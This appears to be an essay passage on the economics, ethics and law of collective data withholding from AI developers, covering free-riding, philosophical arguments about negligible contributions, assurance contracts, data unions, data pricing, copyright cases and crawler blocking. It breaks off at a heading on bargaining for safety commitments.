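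An outsider can also stop a group from cooperating by penalizing its members or interfering with their communication (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2009, *Divide and Conquer*). For example, a company that runs both a chatbot and a search engine could make sites harder to find if they refused to supply training data. This would raise c for every striker without the company paying anyone.

### Data that nobody can take back

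A strike by factory workers can stop production the same day, but a language model keeps answering questions when its contributors strike because their text has already shaped its parameters. If the developer has released those parameters for anyone to download, copies would remain on other people's computers even if the developer deleted its own.

Developers can also train their next models on data they already hold, unless the law or, as with Apertus, their own policy forbids it.

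A data strike therefore mostly affects text that people have not yet written. Suppose the 100 million contributors in the running example produced their 15 trillion tokens at a steady 1.5 trillion a year for ten years. If all of them began withholding new writing today, the developer would have 15 trillion tokens a year from now instead of 16.5 trillion. Under the 2022 constants, its next model's loss would be about 0.002 nats higher than without the strike. A complete one-year strike would thus do slightly less damage than removing a random tenth of the old text. After a five-year strike, the loss would be about 0.009 nats higher than without one.

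These figures leave out the extra value of recent information. A model can't learn from old text about a law passed last week, a new programming language or the result of a recent election. So news organisations and software forums may have more leverage than the scaling law implies, if developers can't get the same information elsewhere. But old collections of writing about Roman history may be almost as useful as new ones.

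The delay also makes free-riding more attractive. Strikers make sacrifices from the first day, while the developer is barely affected until it trains a new model, and perhaps not even then. In the threshold game, contributors who doubt that the strike will last long enough have even less reason to join.

Better methods of machine unlearning, which aim to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, could give contributors more power over text they have already supplied. *The Price of Ignorance* (2026) models users who choose between keeping their data in a model and having it removed. All of them benefit from the model's accuracy, so the free-riders are those who remove their own data and hope that enough others will leave theirs in. In a data strike, the free-riders are the people who leave their data in, because they share the benefit of any concession the developer makes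 to the strikers.

Without reliable unlearning or enforceable deletion, selling is much harder to reverse than striking. A contributor who withholds an unpublished archive can still license it next month, but after licensing it for $4.50, they can't take it back from the developer by rejoining the strike. Each sale therefore permanently reduces the amount of existing text that the strike can withhold.

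## Whether a negligible effect is a reason not to join

The threshold game assumed that contributors count only their own benefit. Many people who might join a data strike also care about others, but they may still think that one person's data is too little to matter. Their argument has three premises:

1. If I withhold my data, nobody will notice any difference in the outcome.
2. If nobody will notice any difference, withholding my data benefits nobody.
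3. I have a reason to bear the cost for other people's sake only if it benefits somebody.

It follows that I have no such reason to withhold my data. Philosophers have disputed all three premises, mostly with examples about voting, charity and buying meat.

### Small effects on many people

The philosopher Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people should compare what happens if they act with what happens if they don't, rather than credit each participant with an equal share of what the group achieves. He imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water, whom four people can save by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins them, each rescuer's equal share is 20 lives. But if the fifth could have saved ten other people somewhere else, those ten die needlessly. Parfit's comparison gives a marginal value, so a contributor can't answer the argument against joining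 a strike by pointing to an equal share of what it achieves, which is $100 in the running example.

Parfit does reject premise 2. In one of his examples, a thousand wounded men lie in a desert, suffering from thirst. A thousand other people each have a pint of water, who can pour it into a cart, to be divided equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint.

Suppose a hundred people have already poured in their water, and that nobody who drinks at least a tenth of a pint would notice an extra thousandth of a pint. If an addition nobody notices can't make thirst less painful, the 101st pint does no good, and neither does any pint after it. A full pint would then relieve thirst no better than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that some benefits are too small for anyone to notice.

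The same reasoning applies to the simplest strike described earlier, in which a royalty rises with the number of strikers. Each striker raises every person's benefit by a thousandth of a cent. Nobody would notice that amount, but across 100 million people it adds up to $1,000, and the striker pays $1.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, doubts that pain can change unnoticeably, but he thinks the argument for inaction still fails. He imagines a victim wired to a machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current by a tiny amount. If the victim's answer to "Are you in pain?" never changed from one switch to the next, it would still be "no" after the thousandth. At least one switch must therefore make a difference the victim can feel.

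Royalties could work the same way. If the developer rounds each payment down to a whole cent, most strikers add nothing to the payments, but every thousandth striker adds a cent to each of 100 million payments, or $1 million. Someone who doesn't know the running total has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that striker, so the expected benefit is again $1,000.

Parfit has a second answer for people who still believe that an unnoticeable benefit is no benefit. He rejects premise 3, arguing that even if an act benefits nobody by itself, a person can have a reason to do it because it is one of a set of acts that together benefit people. But nobody has a reason to pour water into a cart that is already full, and a contributor who knows that a strike needs 10 million people and already has 11 million has no reason of this kind to join.

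### A small chance of a large benefit

When a developer concedes only at a threshold, premise 1 is very likely true of any one striker. Kagan argues that the small chance that it is false is enough to give that striker a reason to join. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 have sold. Most purchases make no difference, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so on average one purchase leads to one more chicken.

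For a strike, the calculation is:

expected benefit to everyone = p × b × n

Here p is the chance of being pivotal, b is the value of the concession to each person, and n is the number of people who receive it. Suppose turnout is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20% of the 100 million contributors, and the threshold lies somewhere in that range. The chance p is then 1 in 20 million, or 5 in 100 million. If the concession is worth $1,000 to each person:

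- The striker's own expected benefit is 0.005 cents, far less than the $1 cost.
- The concession is worth $100 billion in total, so the expected benefit to everyone is $5,000.

A purely selfish contributor should stay out. But joining is worthwhile for anyone who values other people's benefits at more than about a five-thousandth of their own. The figures are the same if the contributor can predict turnout but thinks the developer's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 million.

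Parfit uses this argument to defend voting. He cites an estimate that a voter in a large, closely contested American state has about a one in 100 million chance of deciding a presidential election. With 200 million Americans, voting is worthwhile if the better candidate's victory would bring them an average net benefit greater than half the burden of voting.

In a 2007 article on voting, Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan pointed out that the size of the electorate largely cancels out. In a larger election, each voter is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people. The same is true of the strike. If there were 200 million contributors and turnout could still be anywhere from 0 to 20%, p would halve and n would double, so the expected benefit would remain $5,000.

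Parfit thinks we can usually ignore chances this small when only a few people are at risk, but not when the stakes are enormous or when many people take the same chance. If the designers of nuclear reactors ignored every one-in-a-million daily risk that a component would fail catastrophically, there would soon be a catastrophe, because reactors have many components and run for many days.

Kagan allows an exception for customers who somehow know that exactly 66 other chickens will sell that day and that the butcher reorders only at multiples of 25. They would know that buying one more makes no difference. He thinks such knowledge is rare. Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, rejects the more general claim that expected value solves all these problems, arguing that some have no threshold.

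### When a buffer absorbs the difference

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people often know enough to put their chance of being pivotal far below what this reasoning assumes. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If the man sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. One more sale could in principle lead him to print 5,000 more shirts, but a customer who knows the sales history can be almost certain that it won't, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero.

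The unsold shirts are a buffer between the customer's choice and the printer's. Budolfson argues that a buffer's reliability matters more than its size, and that the chance of being pivotal depends mainly on how far the expected total is from the threshold. The table applies this to a strike in which a contributor expects turnout to be normally distributed, with a mean of 10 million and a standard deviation of 2 million, and the concession is still worth $100 billion in total.

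| Threshold | Chance of being pivotal | Expected benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1 in 5 million | $20,000 |
| 15 million | 1 in 114 million | $880 |
| 20 million | 1 in 1.3 trillion | 7 cents |
| 25 million | 1 in 8 quintillion | About a millionth of a cent |

The number of contributors and the value of the concession are the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 15 million to 20 million is enough to remove a good reason for joining, because the expected benefit no longer covers the $1 cost.

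The way a developer selects text can also reduce the effect of a withdrawal. Suppose a developer collects 20 trillion tokens, ranks them by quality and trains on the best 15 trillion. If a contributor withdraws 150,000 of the selected tokens, the filter replaces them with the 150,000 that ranked just below the cutoff, and the developer loses only the difference in quality. If the filter had already rejected the contributor's text, the withdrawal changes nothing. Repeating the remaining text, as described earlier, reduces the effect further.

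Budolfson's objection is therefore strong against a striker who hopes to win a concession by making the model worse. A developer could also enlarge the buffer on purpose, by stockpiling spare text until no single withdrawal mattered. Budolfson notes that factory farmers could similarly add waste to their supply chains until no single purchase affected how many animals they raised. It would be odd if a deliberate buffer removed every moral reason to object, and Budolfson treats such results as a problem for theories that judge acts only by their consequences.

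The objection is weaker when a developer might respond to something other than damage to the model, such as bad publicity. The T-shirt customer has years of sales figures, but nobody has comparable records of how many people join data strikes or when developers give in. Suppose a contributor is 99% sure that a strike will fall far short, but leaves a 1% chance that turnout is anywhere from 0 to 100 million. The chance of being pivotal is then still about 1 in 10 billion, and the expected benefit to everyone is $10. The buffer is therefore a decisive reason not to join only if the contributor is extremely confident that the strike will fail.

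### Helping without making a difference

The philosopher Julia Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, argues that an act can help even if it makes no difference. She doesn't think every causal contribution helps, because some are superfluous. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out her conditions. An act of some kind can help to bring about an outcome if, at the time:

- the outcome might fail to happen at least partly because too few people act in that way; and
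- it might happen at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates a superfluous act with a ship that is taking on water. The passengers scoop out the water with buckets, but infallible pumps will start just in time if the passengers don't remove enough. If the passengers keep the ship afloat, each bucketful is part of the cause, but it doesn't help because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, each bucketful could help, even if no single one determined whether the ship sank.

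Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) gives a similar variation on Parfit's desert example, in which a perfectly reliable machine will fill the cart to the top however much people pour in. Giving a pint then does nothing for the thirsty men.

A developer that automatically replaces every withdrawn text is like that machine. If replacement were perfect, withholding would not help to weaken the model, however many people joined. But a developer can't perfectly replace rare knowledge, and it could still concede for other reasons. As long as a strike might win a concession because enough people join, and might fail because too few do, Nefsky's account gives each contributor a reason to join without having to estimate p.

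Nefsky also explains why solidarity alone is not enough reason to join. If giving a pint were only meant to express concern for the men, holding up a banner would do just as well. Similarly, a writer who wanted only to express support for a strike could post a message and go on supplying text. A reason to withhold text must therefore depend on what withholding it might achieve.

Fanciullo, in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, objects that Nefsky's account gives the wrong answer in some cases. Suppose a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or none. Adding one pint seems pointless either way, yet the outcome might still fail partly for lack of water. Nefsky could reply that only people's acts count, and a mechanism doesn't act. But then a person would have no reason to help if 9,999 separate mechanisms each held one pint, even though the odds and the effect of their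 pint could be the same as with 9,999 people.

A blogger could face a similar choice if one hosting company were about to decide whether to block AI crawlers from ten million other blogs. It is hard to see how blocking crawlers from one more blog would help, whichever way the company decides.

Nefsky criticises expected-value arguments because the reasons they supply can be so weak that a small inconvenience outweighs them. Asker argues that Nefsky's own account can't provide a strong enough reason in all the relevant cases either. For a contributor to a data strike, Nefsky's account is most useful as a test of whether withholding is superfluous. It gives little guidance on whether the reason to withhold is worth $1 or $1,000.

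### Contributors who reason alike

All these arguments treat other people's choices as independent of the contributor's own. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter questions this for people who reason in the same way. In 1983 he invited twenty friends to play a game in which each chose once, without consulting the others, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player was paired with all nineteen others, and the same choice applied in every pairing. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. If one cooperated and the other defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator nothing.

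Defecting paid more whatever the others did, but each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and only $19 if everyone defected. Hofstadter argued that if there is one rational answer, all rational players will reach it, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 correctly will both get 39. He concluded that each player should compare only the outcomes where everyone makes the same choice, and therefore cooperate. He called this thinking superrational.

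Most of his friends disagreed. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Some of the cooperators had other reasons, and one had flipped a coin.

Superrational contributors would not all join a strike that needed only 10 million of them, because the other 90 million would pay for nothing. Each could instead use dice to decide, as Hofstadter suggests for a related puzzle in which only one person should act. If each of the 100 million joined with a probability of 10.02%, an average of 10.02 million would join, and the strike would almost certainly reach its threshold. Each person would pay about 10 cents on average for a concession worth $1,000.

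Hofstadter's argument needs strong conditions. The players must be in the same position, decide by reason alone, and rely on one another to do so, knowing that the others rely on them too. He accepts that people whose decisions are independent should defect. He also says that if you waver slightly, you can expect everyone else to waver too, which gives you more reason to waver.

A newspaper, a blogger and a chemist who writes test questions have different costs and aims, so these conditions don't hold for contributors as a whole. LessWrong's page on superrationality notes that Hofstadter never published a full theory of it. It is unclear how his reasoning should extend to people who are only partly alike.

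Evidential decision theory offers a way to handle partial similarity. It recommends the act that gives the most reason to expect a good outcome, whereas causal decision theory considers only what the act would cause. According to *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024), nearly everyone writing on these problems has assumed the causal view.

The difference can be large even when people are only loosely alike. Suppose a contributor regards herself as typical and knows the decisions of 1,000 others chosen at random. Her own decision is then one more observation. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a standard statistical rule, her estimate of the share who join is about a thousandth higher if she joins than if she doesn't. Among 100 million people, she would expect about 100,000 more strikers.

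If the developer's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 million, 100,000 more strikers raise the chance of success by half a percentage point. That increase is worth $5 to the contributor herself, so under evidential decision theory she should pay the $1 even if she is selfish. Under causal decision theory, she should consider only the one striker she adds, which is worth 0.005 cents to her.

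A causal decision theorist would object that her choice doesn't affect what the other 100,000 people do. It only changes what she believes about them, so the good news she would get by joining is no reason to join. An evidential decision theorist can answer that when enough people follow the evidential rule, they tend to get the concession.

The evidential argument also weakens as a contributor learns what others have decided. If she knew the decisions of a million others, her own would shift her estimate by only about 100 strikers, worth half a cent to her. Under the same assumptions, joining stops being worthwhile for a selfish contributor once she knows more than about 5,000 other people's decisions. She may also get most of the evidence her choice would provide by noticing which way she is inclined before she acts. Correlated choice is therefore a real consideration for small groups of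 like-minded people who can't observe one another, but a weak basis for a strike of millions that publishes its membership.

### When the stakes point the other way

The $5,000 figure assumes that the concession is worth $1,000 to each contributor and costs nobody else anything. But a $100 billion royalty to contributors would cost the developer's shareholders, staff or customers $100 billion. Someone who cares equally about everyone would count both the gain and the loss, so the expected benefit would fall to about zero, unless the money did more good for the contributors than for the people who lost it, or the contributors had a right to it. A change in how the model behaves could benefit many people without an equal loss to others, although whether a strike would bring about a good change is a separate question.

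A concession could also do more harm than good. Suppose it is worth $1,000 to each of the 100 million contributors but makes the model $120 less useful to each of a billion users. The net loss is $20 billion. With p at 5 in 100 million, joining the strike has an expected cost of $1,000, summed over everyone affected. Someone who believed this would have a reason to keep supplying data, and perhaps to supply more.

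Withholding can harm users even if the developer never concedes. If accuracy falls by a percentage point for every thousandth of a nat, as supposed earlier, withholding one contributor's text lowers it by about two parts in a billion. A model that answers a billion questions a day would then give about two more wrong answers daily. Someone who justifies a strike by its tiny effects on millions of people has to count this harm too. The developer's filtering and repetition of data reduce the harm, but also the pressure that the strike is meant to create. The loss of accuracy would be a benefit if people mostly used the model to defraud others.

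Contributors will often be unsure whether a concession would do good or harm. If it is equally likely to gain or lose the world $100 billion, the expected benefit of joining is zero, and the $1 cost is a reason to stay out. If the odds are 55 to 45 in favour of a gain, the expected benefit of joining is $500.

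## Arrangements that make joint withholding possible

For contributors who count only their own benefit, the chance of deciding the outcome of a strike of millions is too small to justify even a $1 cost. An organiser can try to lower that cost, reserve some of the benefit for people who take part, combine many small decisions into one large enough to affect the outcome, or penalise defection.

### Pledges that bind only if enough people make them

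An assurance contract lets people pledge to withhold their data only if enough others pledge too, which makes them less likely to give something up without effect. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter applies the same rule to money, charging backers only if a project reaches its funding goal.

Suppose a strike needs 10 million people, and a contributor sees a 50% chance of that many pledging. The expected cost of pledging is 50 cents, compared with $1 for striking without a contract. The contract removes the risk of striking in vain, but the expected gain in the earlier example was at most 13 cents, so a selfish contributor would still not pledge and would try to free-ride on a strike by others.

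The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (1998). The organiser also pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the effort fails. Suppose ten medical publishers could win a concession worth $100,000 to each, but only if all ten withhold their books. Withholding costs each publisher $20,000. The organiser charges each a $10,000 fee if all ten pledge, and otherwise pays $5,000 to each one that did. A publisher's payoffs are:

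| | The other nine all pledge | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Pledge** | $100,000 − $20,000 − $10,000 = $70,000 | $5,000 |
| **Refuse** | $0 | $0 |

Pledging pays more in both columns, so it is the dominant choice. All ten publishers therefore pledge, and the organiser collects $100,000 in fees without paying any bonuses. If no bonus were offered, a publisher that expected another to refuse would gain nothing by pledging, and all ten might stay out.

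The result depends on requiring every publisher to pledge. If nine were enough, the tenth could refuse and get the full $100,000, so pledging would no longer be a dominant strategy. The bonus would still rule out the outcome where nobody pledges, because any publisher could collect $5,000 by being the only one to pledge.

The contract is also easy to break because it requires every publisher to take part. A developer could pay one publisher slightly more than $70,000 to refuse, and the organiser would owe the other nine $45,000. The publishers must also believe that the developer will give in. If they think the chance of a concession is only 20%, its expected value is $20,000, less than the $30,000 they would pay in costs and fees.

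In a strike of millions, the bonus has to provide nearly all the incentive to pledge. When turnout could be anywhere from 5 million to 15 million, the chance of making the deciding pledge is worth only a hundredth of a cent, so the bonus has to be about $1 to offset the cost of joining. If the strike failed with 7.5 million pledges, the organiser would owe about $7.5 million. Some people might also pledge only because they expected the strike to fail and wanted the bonus.

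Timothy Cason, Tabarrok and Robertas Zubrickas found in laboratory experiments that bonuses for early pledges made crowdfunding more likely to succeed. That is encouraging, but crowdfunding sites can collect the money automatically, whereas a pledge to act may be hard to enforce. In 2016 the Free State Project, an American libertarian group, reached its target of 20,000 pledges to move to New Hampshire within five years, but only about 6,000 people had moved by 2022.

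Data pledges could be easier to enforce. A blogging platform could store its users' pledges and block AI crawlers from their sites once the total reached the threshold. Anyone who wanted to defect would then have to change a setting.

### Data unions and collective bargaining

In *Radical Markets* (2018), the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed that people treat the data they produce as labour and form data unions. These unions would bargain with technology companies, vouch for the quality of their members' data and call strikes.

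A union mainly raises the chance that a refusal will affect the developer. One translator's refusal makes no difference, but a union's refusal on behalf of 50,000 translators might. In the earlier example, their work was worth $20 million to the developer and organising them cost $2 million, so each member could gain up to $360. If only members are paid, translators have a reason to join. But if the union wins a change in how the model treats translated text, non-members benefit too, and translators again have a reason to free-ride.

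Vincent, Prewitt and Li make a broader case for such organisations in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025). Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition between sellers drives its price towards zero. They argue that AI makes this worse by helping large companies extract value from anything public. They propose that journalists, researchers and other producers appoint representatives who control access to members' work and could negotiate over payment, reporting and what a developer may use the data for. The abstract of the published version focuses on small and medium-sized producers.

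Vincent and colleagues suggest that competition law may be the most basic obstacle to joint withholding. American law generally forbids independent sellers from agreeing on prices or jointly refusing to sell. Employees' unions are exempt, but most people whose text is in a training set don't work for the developer. In 1983, private lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, DC, refused new cases to demand higher fees from the city. The city agreed within about two weeks, but in 1990 the Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal price-fixing.

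Vincent and colleagues want regulators to issue guidance or "safe harbour" rules that let information producers form joint ventures. They acknowledge that collective action by labour could create a cartel that harms the market. A safe harbour would have to let bloggers bargain together without letting a few large publishers fix prices.

A union must also check its members' data. Someone could join with text they don't own, sell the same archive elsewhere, or use a chatbot to write thousands of pages and claim payment for them. Vincent and colleagues call for systems that hold data in escrow, record where it came from and estimate its value. Such systems can show whether a member has given the union a file, but they can't easily show that no other copy exists.

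Existing projects avoid some of these problems by collecting new data. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* describes a legal framework that the organisation developed with artists, lawyers and researchers to manage a set of recordings by British choirs. A developer can't find these recordings in an old web crawl, so the choirs have something to withhold. RadicalxChange is also building an intermediary for news organisations. RadicalxChange advocates these arrangements, and its account includes no evidence yet that either project has won better terms from a developer.

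Most large deals so far have involved companies that already control other people's work. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 publicly known data deals. Only 16 disclosed an amount, and these totalled at least $677.3 million. Six deals mentioned sharing revenue with the people who created the data, and the only published figure for such a deal was $2,500. Reddit had signed licences worth $203 million by early 2024 but paid nothing to the volunteers who wrote its content.

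Reddit's terms of service let it license millions of people's posts without a union to coordinate the writers. Selling the posts together made them valuable, but the writers had no control over the sale or the proceeds.

### Why measured values make poor prices

A union that wins a payment has to divide it among its members. Paying them their leave-one-out or Shapley values can encourage them to lie about what it costs them to share data, even though it may look fair. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, study a market in which only the sellers know these costs. Each seller reports a cost, and the market buys the mix of data that gives the greatest benefit after subtracting the reported costs.

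Suppose a developer can buy photographs from two agencies, Alder and Birch. Without Alder, its best option is a model worth $70,000, built with photographs that cost Birch $30,000 to supply. If Alder reports its true cost, the developer buys Alder's whole archive and a little from Birch. If Alder claims twice that cost, the developer buys half of Alder's archive and more from Birch. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

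| | Alder tells the truth | Alder doubles its reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the model | 100 | 98 |
| Alder's true cost | 20 | 10 |
| Birch's cost | 10 | 25 |
| Leave-one-out payment to Alder | 100 − 70 = 30 | 98 − 70 = 28 |
| Alder's profit | 10 | 18 |

Alder gains $8,000 by lying. Birch's extra photographs keep the model almost as good, and the leave-one-out payment gives Alder credit for that quality without deducting what the photographs cost Birch. The lie reduces the total benefit after true costs from $70,000 to $63,000.

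Fan and colleagues show that sellers can also profit by overstating their costs under Shapley payments. In their simulation, three sellers supplied data for estimating an average. A seller with a true cost of 5 made the most profit by reporting a cost of 9 under leave-one-out payments and 8 under Shapley payments.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, a standard tool of auction theory, corrects the problem by deducting any increase in other sellers' costs. Each seller receives their cost plus whatever their participation adds to the total benefit. Alder would receive $50,000 for telling the truth and $33,000 for lying, leaving profits of $30,000 and $23,000. Telling the truth becomes more profitable, although the developer pays more.

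Fan and colleagues also prove that the Myerson payment is the smallest that encourages honesty without leaving any seller worse off. It equals the VCG payment when nothing restricts the mix of data the developer can buy. But calculating VCG payments means retraining the model once for each seller, without that seller's data, which would be impractical for 100 million people.

Payments that encourage contributors to report their costs honestly also don't make interchangeable data more valuable. A contributor whose text adds 24 cents of value and costs 10 cents to share would receive about 24 cents. If sharing cost $1, the developer should not buy the text. When developers also don't disclose what the data is worth to them, as is usually the case, no payment rule can always ensure honest reporting, voluntary participation and efficient trades without an outside subsidy.

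*Fairshare Data Pricing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) defends basing prices on measured values, arguing that developers who underpay will eventually run out of sellers. In the paper's model, the fair price is the most a developer would pay, given its budget and the data's measured value. A seller who receives half that price has a 50% chance of returning for the next round.

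Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 rounds with two developers and ten sellers. Paying sellers about 10% of their data's average contribution helped developers at first, but sellers then left the market. The developer with the larger budget did best over the whole period by paying the fair price. The developer with the smaller budget did worse at first but also gained in the long run.

This is a good argument for paying expert annotators properly, because a developer needs them to come back. It is weaker for bloggers, because the developer keeps their old posts and can find similar ones elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's costs and values, so they do not solve the problem of dishonest reports. Their experiments used fine-tuning data and models with up to about a billion parameters.

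### Meta's licensing talks and its alternative to a deal

Even a well-organised seller can demand only as much as the buyer would lose by refusing the deal. The order in *Kadrey v. Meta*, from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes in detail how this affected authors.

Meta at first tried to license books from several major publishers, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. But individual authors usually held the training rights, and no organisation licensed those rights collectively. Publishers that did hold the rights held them only for particular regions. Some publishers apparently ignored Meta's approaches, and only one proposed a price.

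Meta already had an alternative to licensing. In October 2022, it downloaded the pirate library LibGen to test whether the books would improve its models, intending to arrange licences if they did. In spring 2023, after failing to get licences and referring the matter to Zuckerberg, it decided to train on the pirated copies. It then confirmed that LibGen contained most of the books available from some of the publishers it was negotiating with, and abandoned the talks.

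Economists call a buyer's best alternative to a deal its outside option. The most a developer should pay for a licence is:

highest price = value with the licence − value of the outside option

Suppose a library of books would add $300 million to the value of a model. If the developer can't get the books any other way, it should be willing to pay up to that much for a licence. If it can download them for free, with a 10% chance of having to pay $600 million in court, the expected cost of piracy is $60 million, so the developer should pay no more than that for a licence. An authors' society would make negotiating easier, but it couldn't raise this limit unless it also made piracy riskier or harder.

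The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers has licensed its members' songs collectively since 1914, so a radio station doesn't have to negotiate with each songwriter. Its German counterpart, GEMA, won a ruling in a Munich court in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics its models had memorised. A society like this can reserve licence payments for its members, and it lowers each member's costs by paying for lawsuits.

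Governments can also require companies to bargain, but a company may prefer to do without the product. After Canada passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for news, Google agreed to pay publishers C$100 million a year through a single organisation. Meta instead blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada. The law concerned news on platforms, not AI training, but a union of writers would also risk a company choosing to do without their work.

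### Why Anthropic paid about $3,000 a book

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in 2024. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books. According to the official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, the first payments were due in the week of 23 November 2026 and cover about 70% of each award.

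In the running example, a long novel's worth of text had a marginal value of about 24 cents. The settlement paid roughly 12,500 times as much because the payment wasn't based on how much a book improved Claude. The judge had ruled that training on the books was lawful but that Anthropic had broken the law by building a permanent library of pirated copies.

Under American copyright law, a court can award owners $750 to $30,000 per registered work without proof of loss, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, the minimum would be about $360 million and the maximum about $72 billion. ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI and copyright, points out that the ruling in favour of training did not reduce these potential damages.

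A class action changes the free-riding game in several ways. It includes every eligible owner who doesn't opt out, so in the Anthropic copyright case three authors could act for the owners of hundreds of thousands of books. Lawyers take the case for a share of any award, so the cost to most members is close to zero. Only people who file a claim get paid, but filing is easy compared with striking. Owners had claimed about 91% of the books by the time the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Some members objected that the payment was too small or the lawyers' share too large, but the judge overruled them (TechSpot, *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, 2026).

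The case made piracy much more expensive, but it gave authors little power over future training and no right to refuse it. In the settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not to retrain its models without the books. The judge had held that the company could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A company may therefore be able to buy a single copy of a book, for perhaps $20, instead of a licence.

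The writers suing Meta in *Kadrey* have tried the same route. The judge treated Meta's downloads as part of its training, so the writers could not win on piracy alone. They still had a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them, because its file-sharing software can upload and download at the same time. In late 2025, they asked the court to let them expand the case.

American law on training itself was still unsettled in November 2026 (Williams, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*). The two judges who ruled on books in June 2025 disagreed about competition from AI-written work. The *Bartz* judge compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write. The *Kadrey* judge rejected the comparison because one person with a chatbot can produce countless competing works. He added that a developer who lost such a case would often have to pay for a licence but not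 necessarily stop training.

In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the court rejected the fair-use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on a competitor's summaries of court opinions. The court stressed that Ross's system did not generate text, but copyright lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in generative AI cases, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. If higher courts decide that developers need permission, withholding will become much more powerful, because developers could no longer fall back on copying the data for free.

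### Crawler controls and defaults

Website owners can use robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, which takes almost no effort. A survey of 100 leading British and American news sites by the marketing company BuzzStream, reported in January 2026, found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects training data.

Blocking can still cost a publisher money if it makes the site harder to find. Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman estimated in a December 2025 paper that large publishers who blocked AI crawlers lost 23% of total traffic and 14% of human visitors. For a publisher that depends on advertising, that loss could cost much more than the $1 in the running example.

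Crawlers also seem to be ignoring robots.txt more often. TollBit, a company that helps websites charge AI crawlers, reported that the share of requests in which AI bots ignored the file rose from 3.3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem, but independent research has also found noncompliance. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a Duke University study, found that bots complied less often with stricter instructions and that some types, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file at all.

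Network companies can enforce a block by refusing to send pages to crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites. Over a million existing customers had already chosen to block them. A default like this makes joining easier because site owners withhold their data by doing nothing. It also means that one company's choice can affect millions of sites.

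Cloudflare also began testing a system that lets owners charge crawlers by the page. In the running example, one contributor's 170 web pages have a marginal value of 24 cents, so a developer should pay at most about 0.14 cents a page. At that price, a blogger would earn almost nothing, while a site with 10 million similar pages could earn up to about $14,000 each time a developer collected them all. Sites with scarce or very recent information could charge more.

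In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. The 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has reserved that right. For online material, the owner must do this in a machine-readable form. European authors therefore have to act to withhold their work, whereas a rule requiring permission would make withholding the default.

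Developers choose the defaults for data they collect directly. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their conversations, with permission on by default. Defaults can have large effects even when they are easy to change. In a 2001 study of an American company's pension plan, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea found that 86% of employees took part when the company enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% when they had to sign up.

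If people treated data settings the way they treated pension enrollment, 14% would withhold their data when sharing was the default and 51% when it was not. Among 100 million contributors, changing the default would add 37 million people to a strike, which needed only 10 million in the threshold example. Pensions and chatbot conversations are very different, so the true effect could be much smaller. Even so, a campaign to change one company's default may be more practical than persuading 10 million people to change their own settings.

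## Withholding data to influence how a model is aligned

Many people who might withhold data want to change a model's alignment, meaning how it behaves and what it aims at. Such a change is harder to observe than a royalty payment. Even a perfectly coordinated strike may do little to bring it about, and could make the model's behaviour worse.

Withholding could affect alignment in four ways. Contributors could demand a safety commitment in exchange for their data, or alter the model directly by changing the mix of text it learns from. People who rate a model's answers or write tests for it could withhold that work. Users could take their data to a company they consider more careful.

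### Bargaining for a safety commitment

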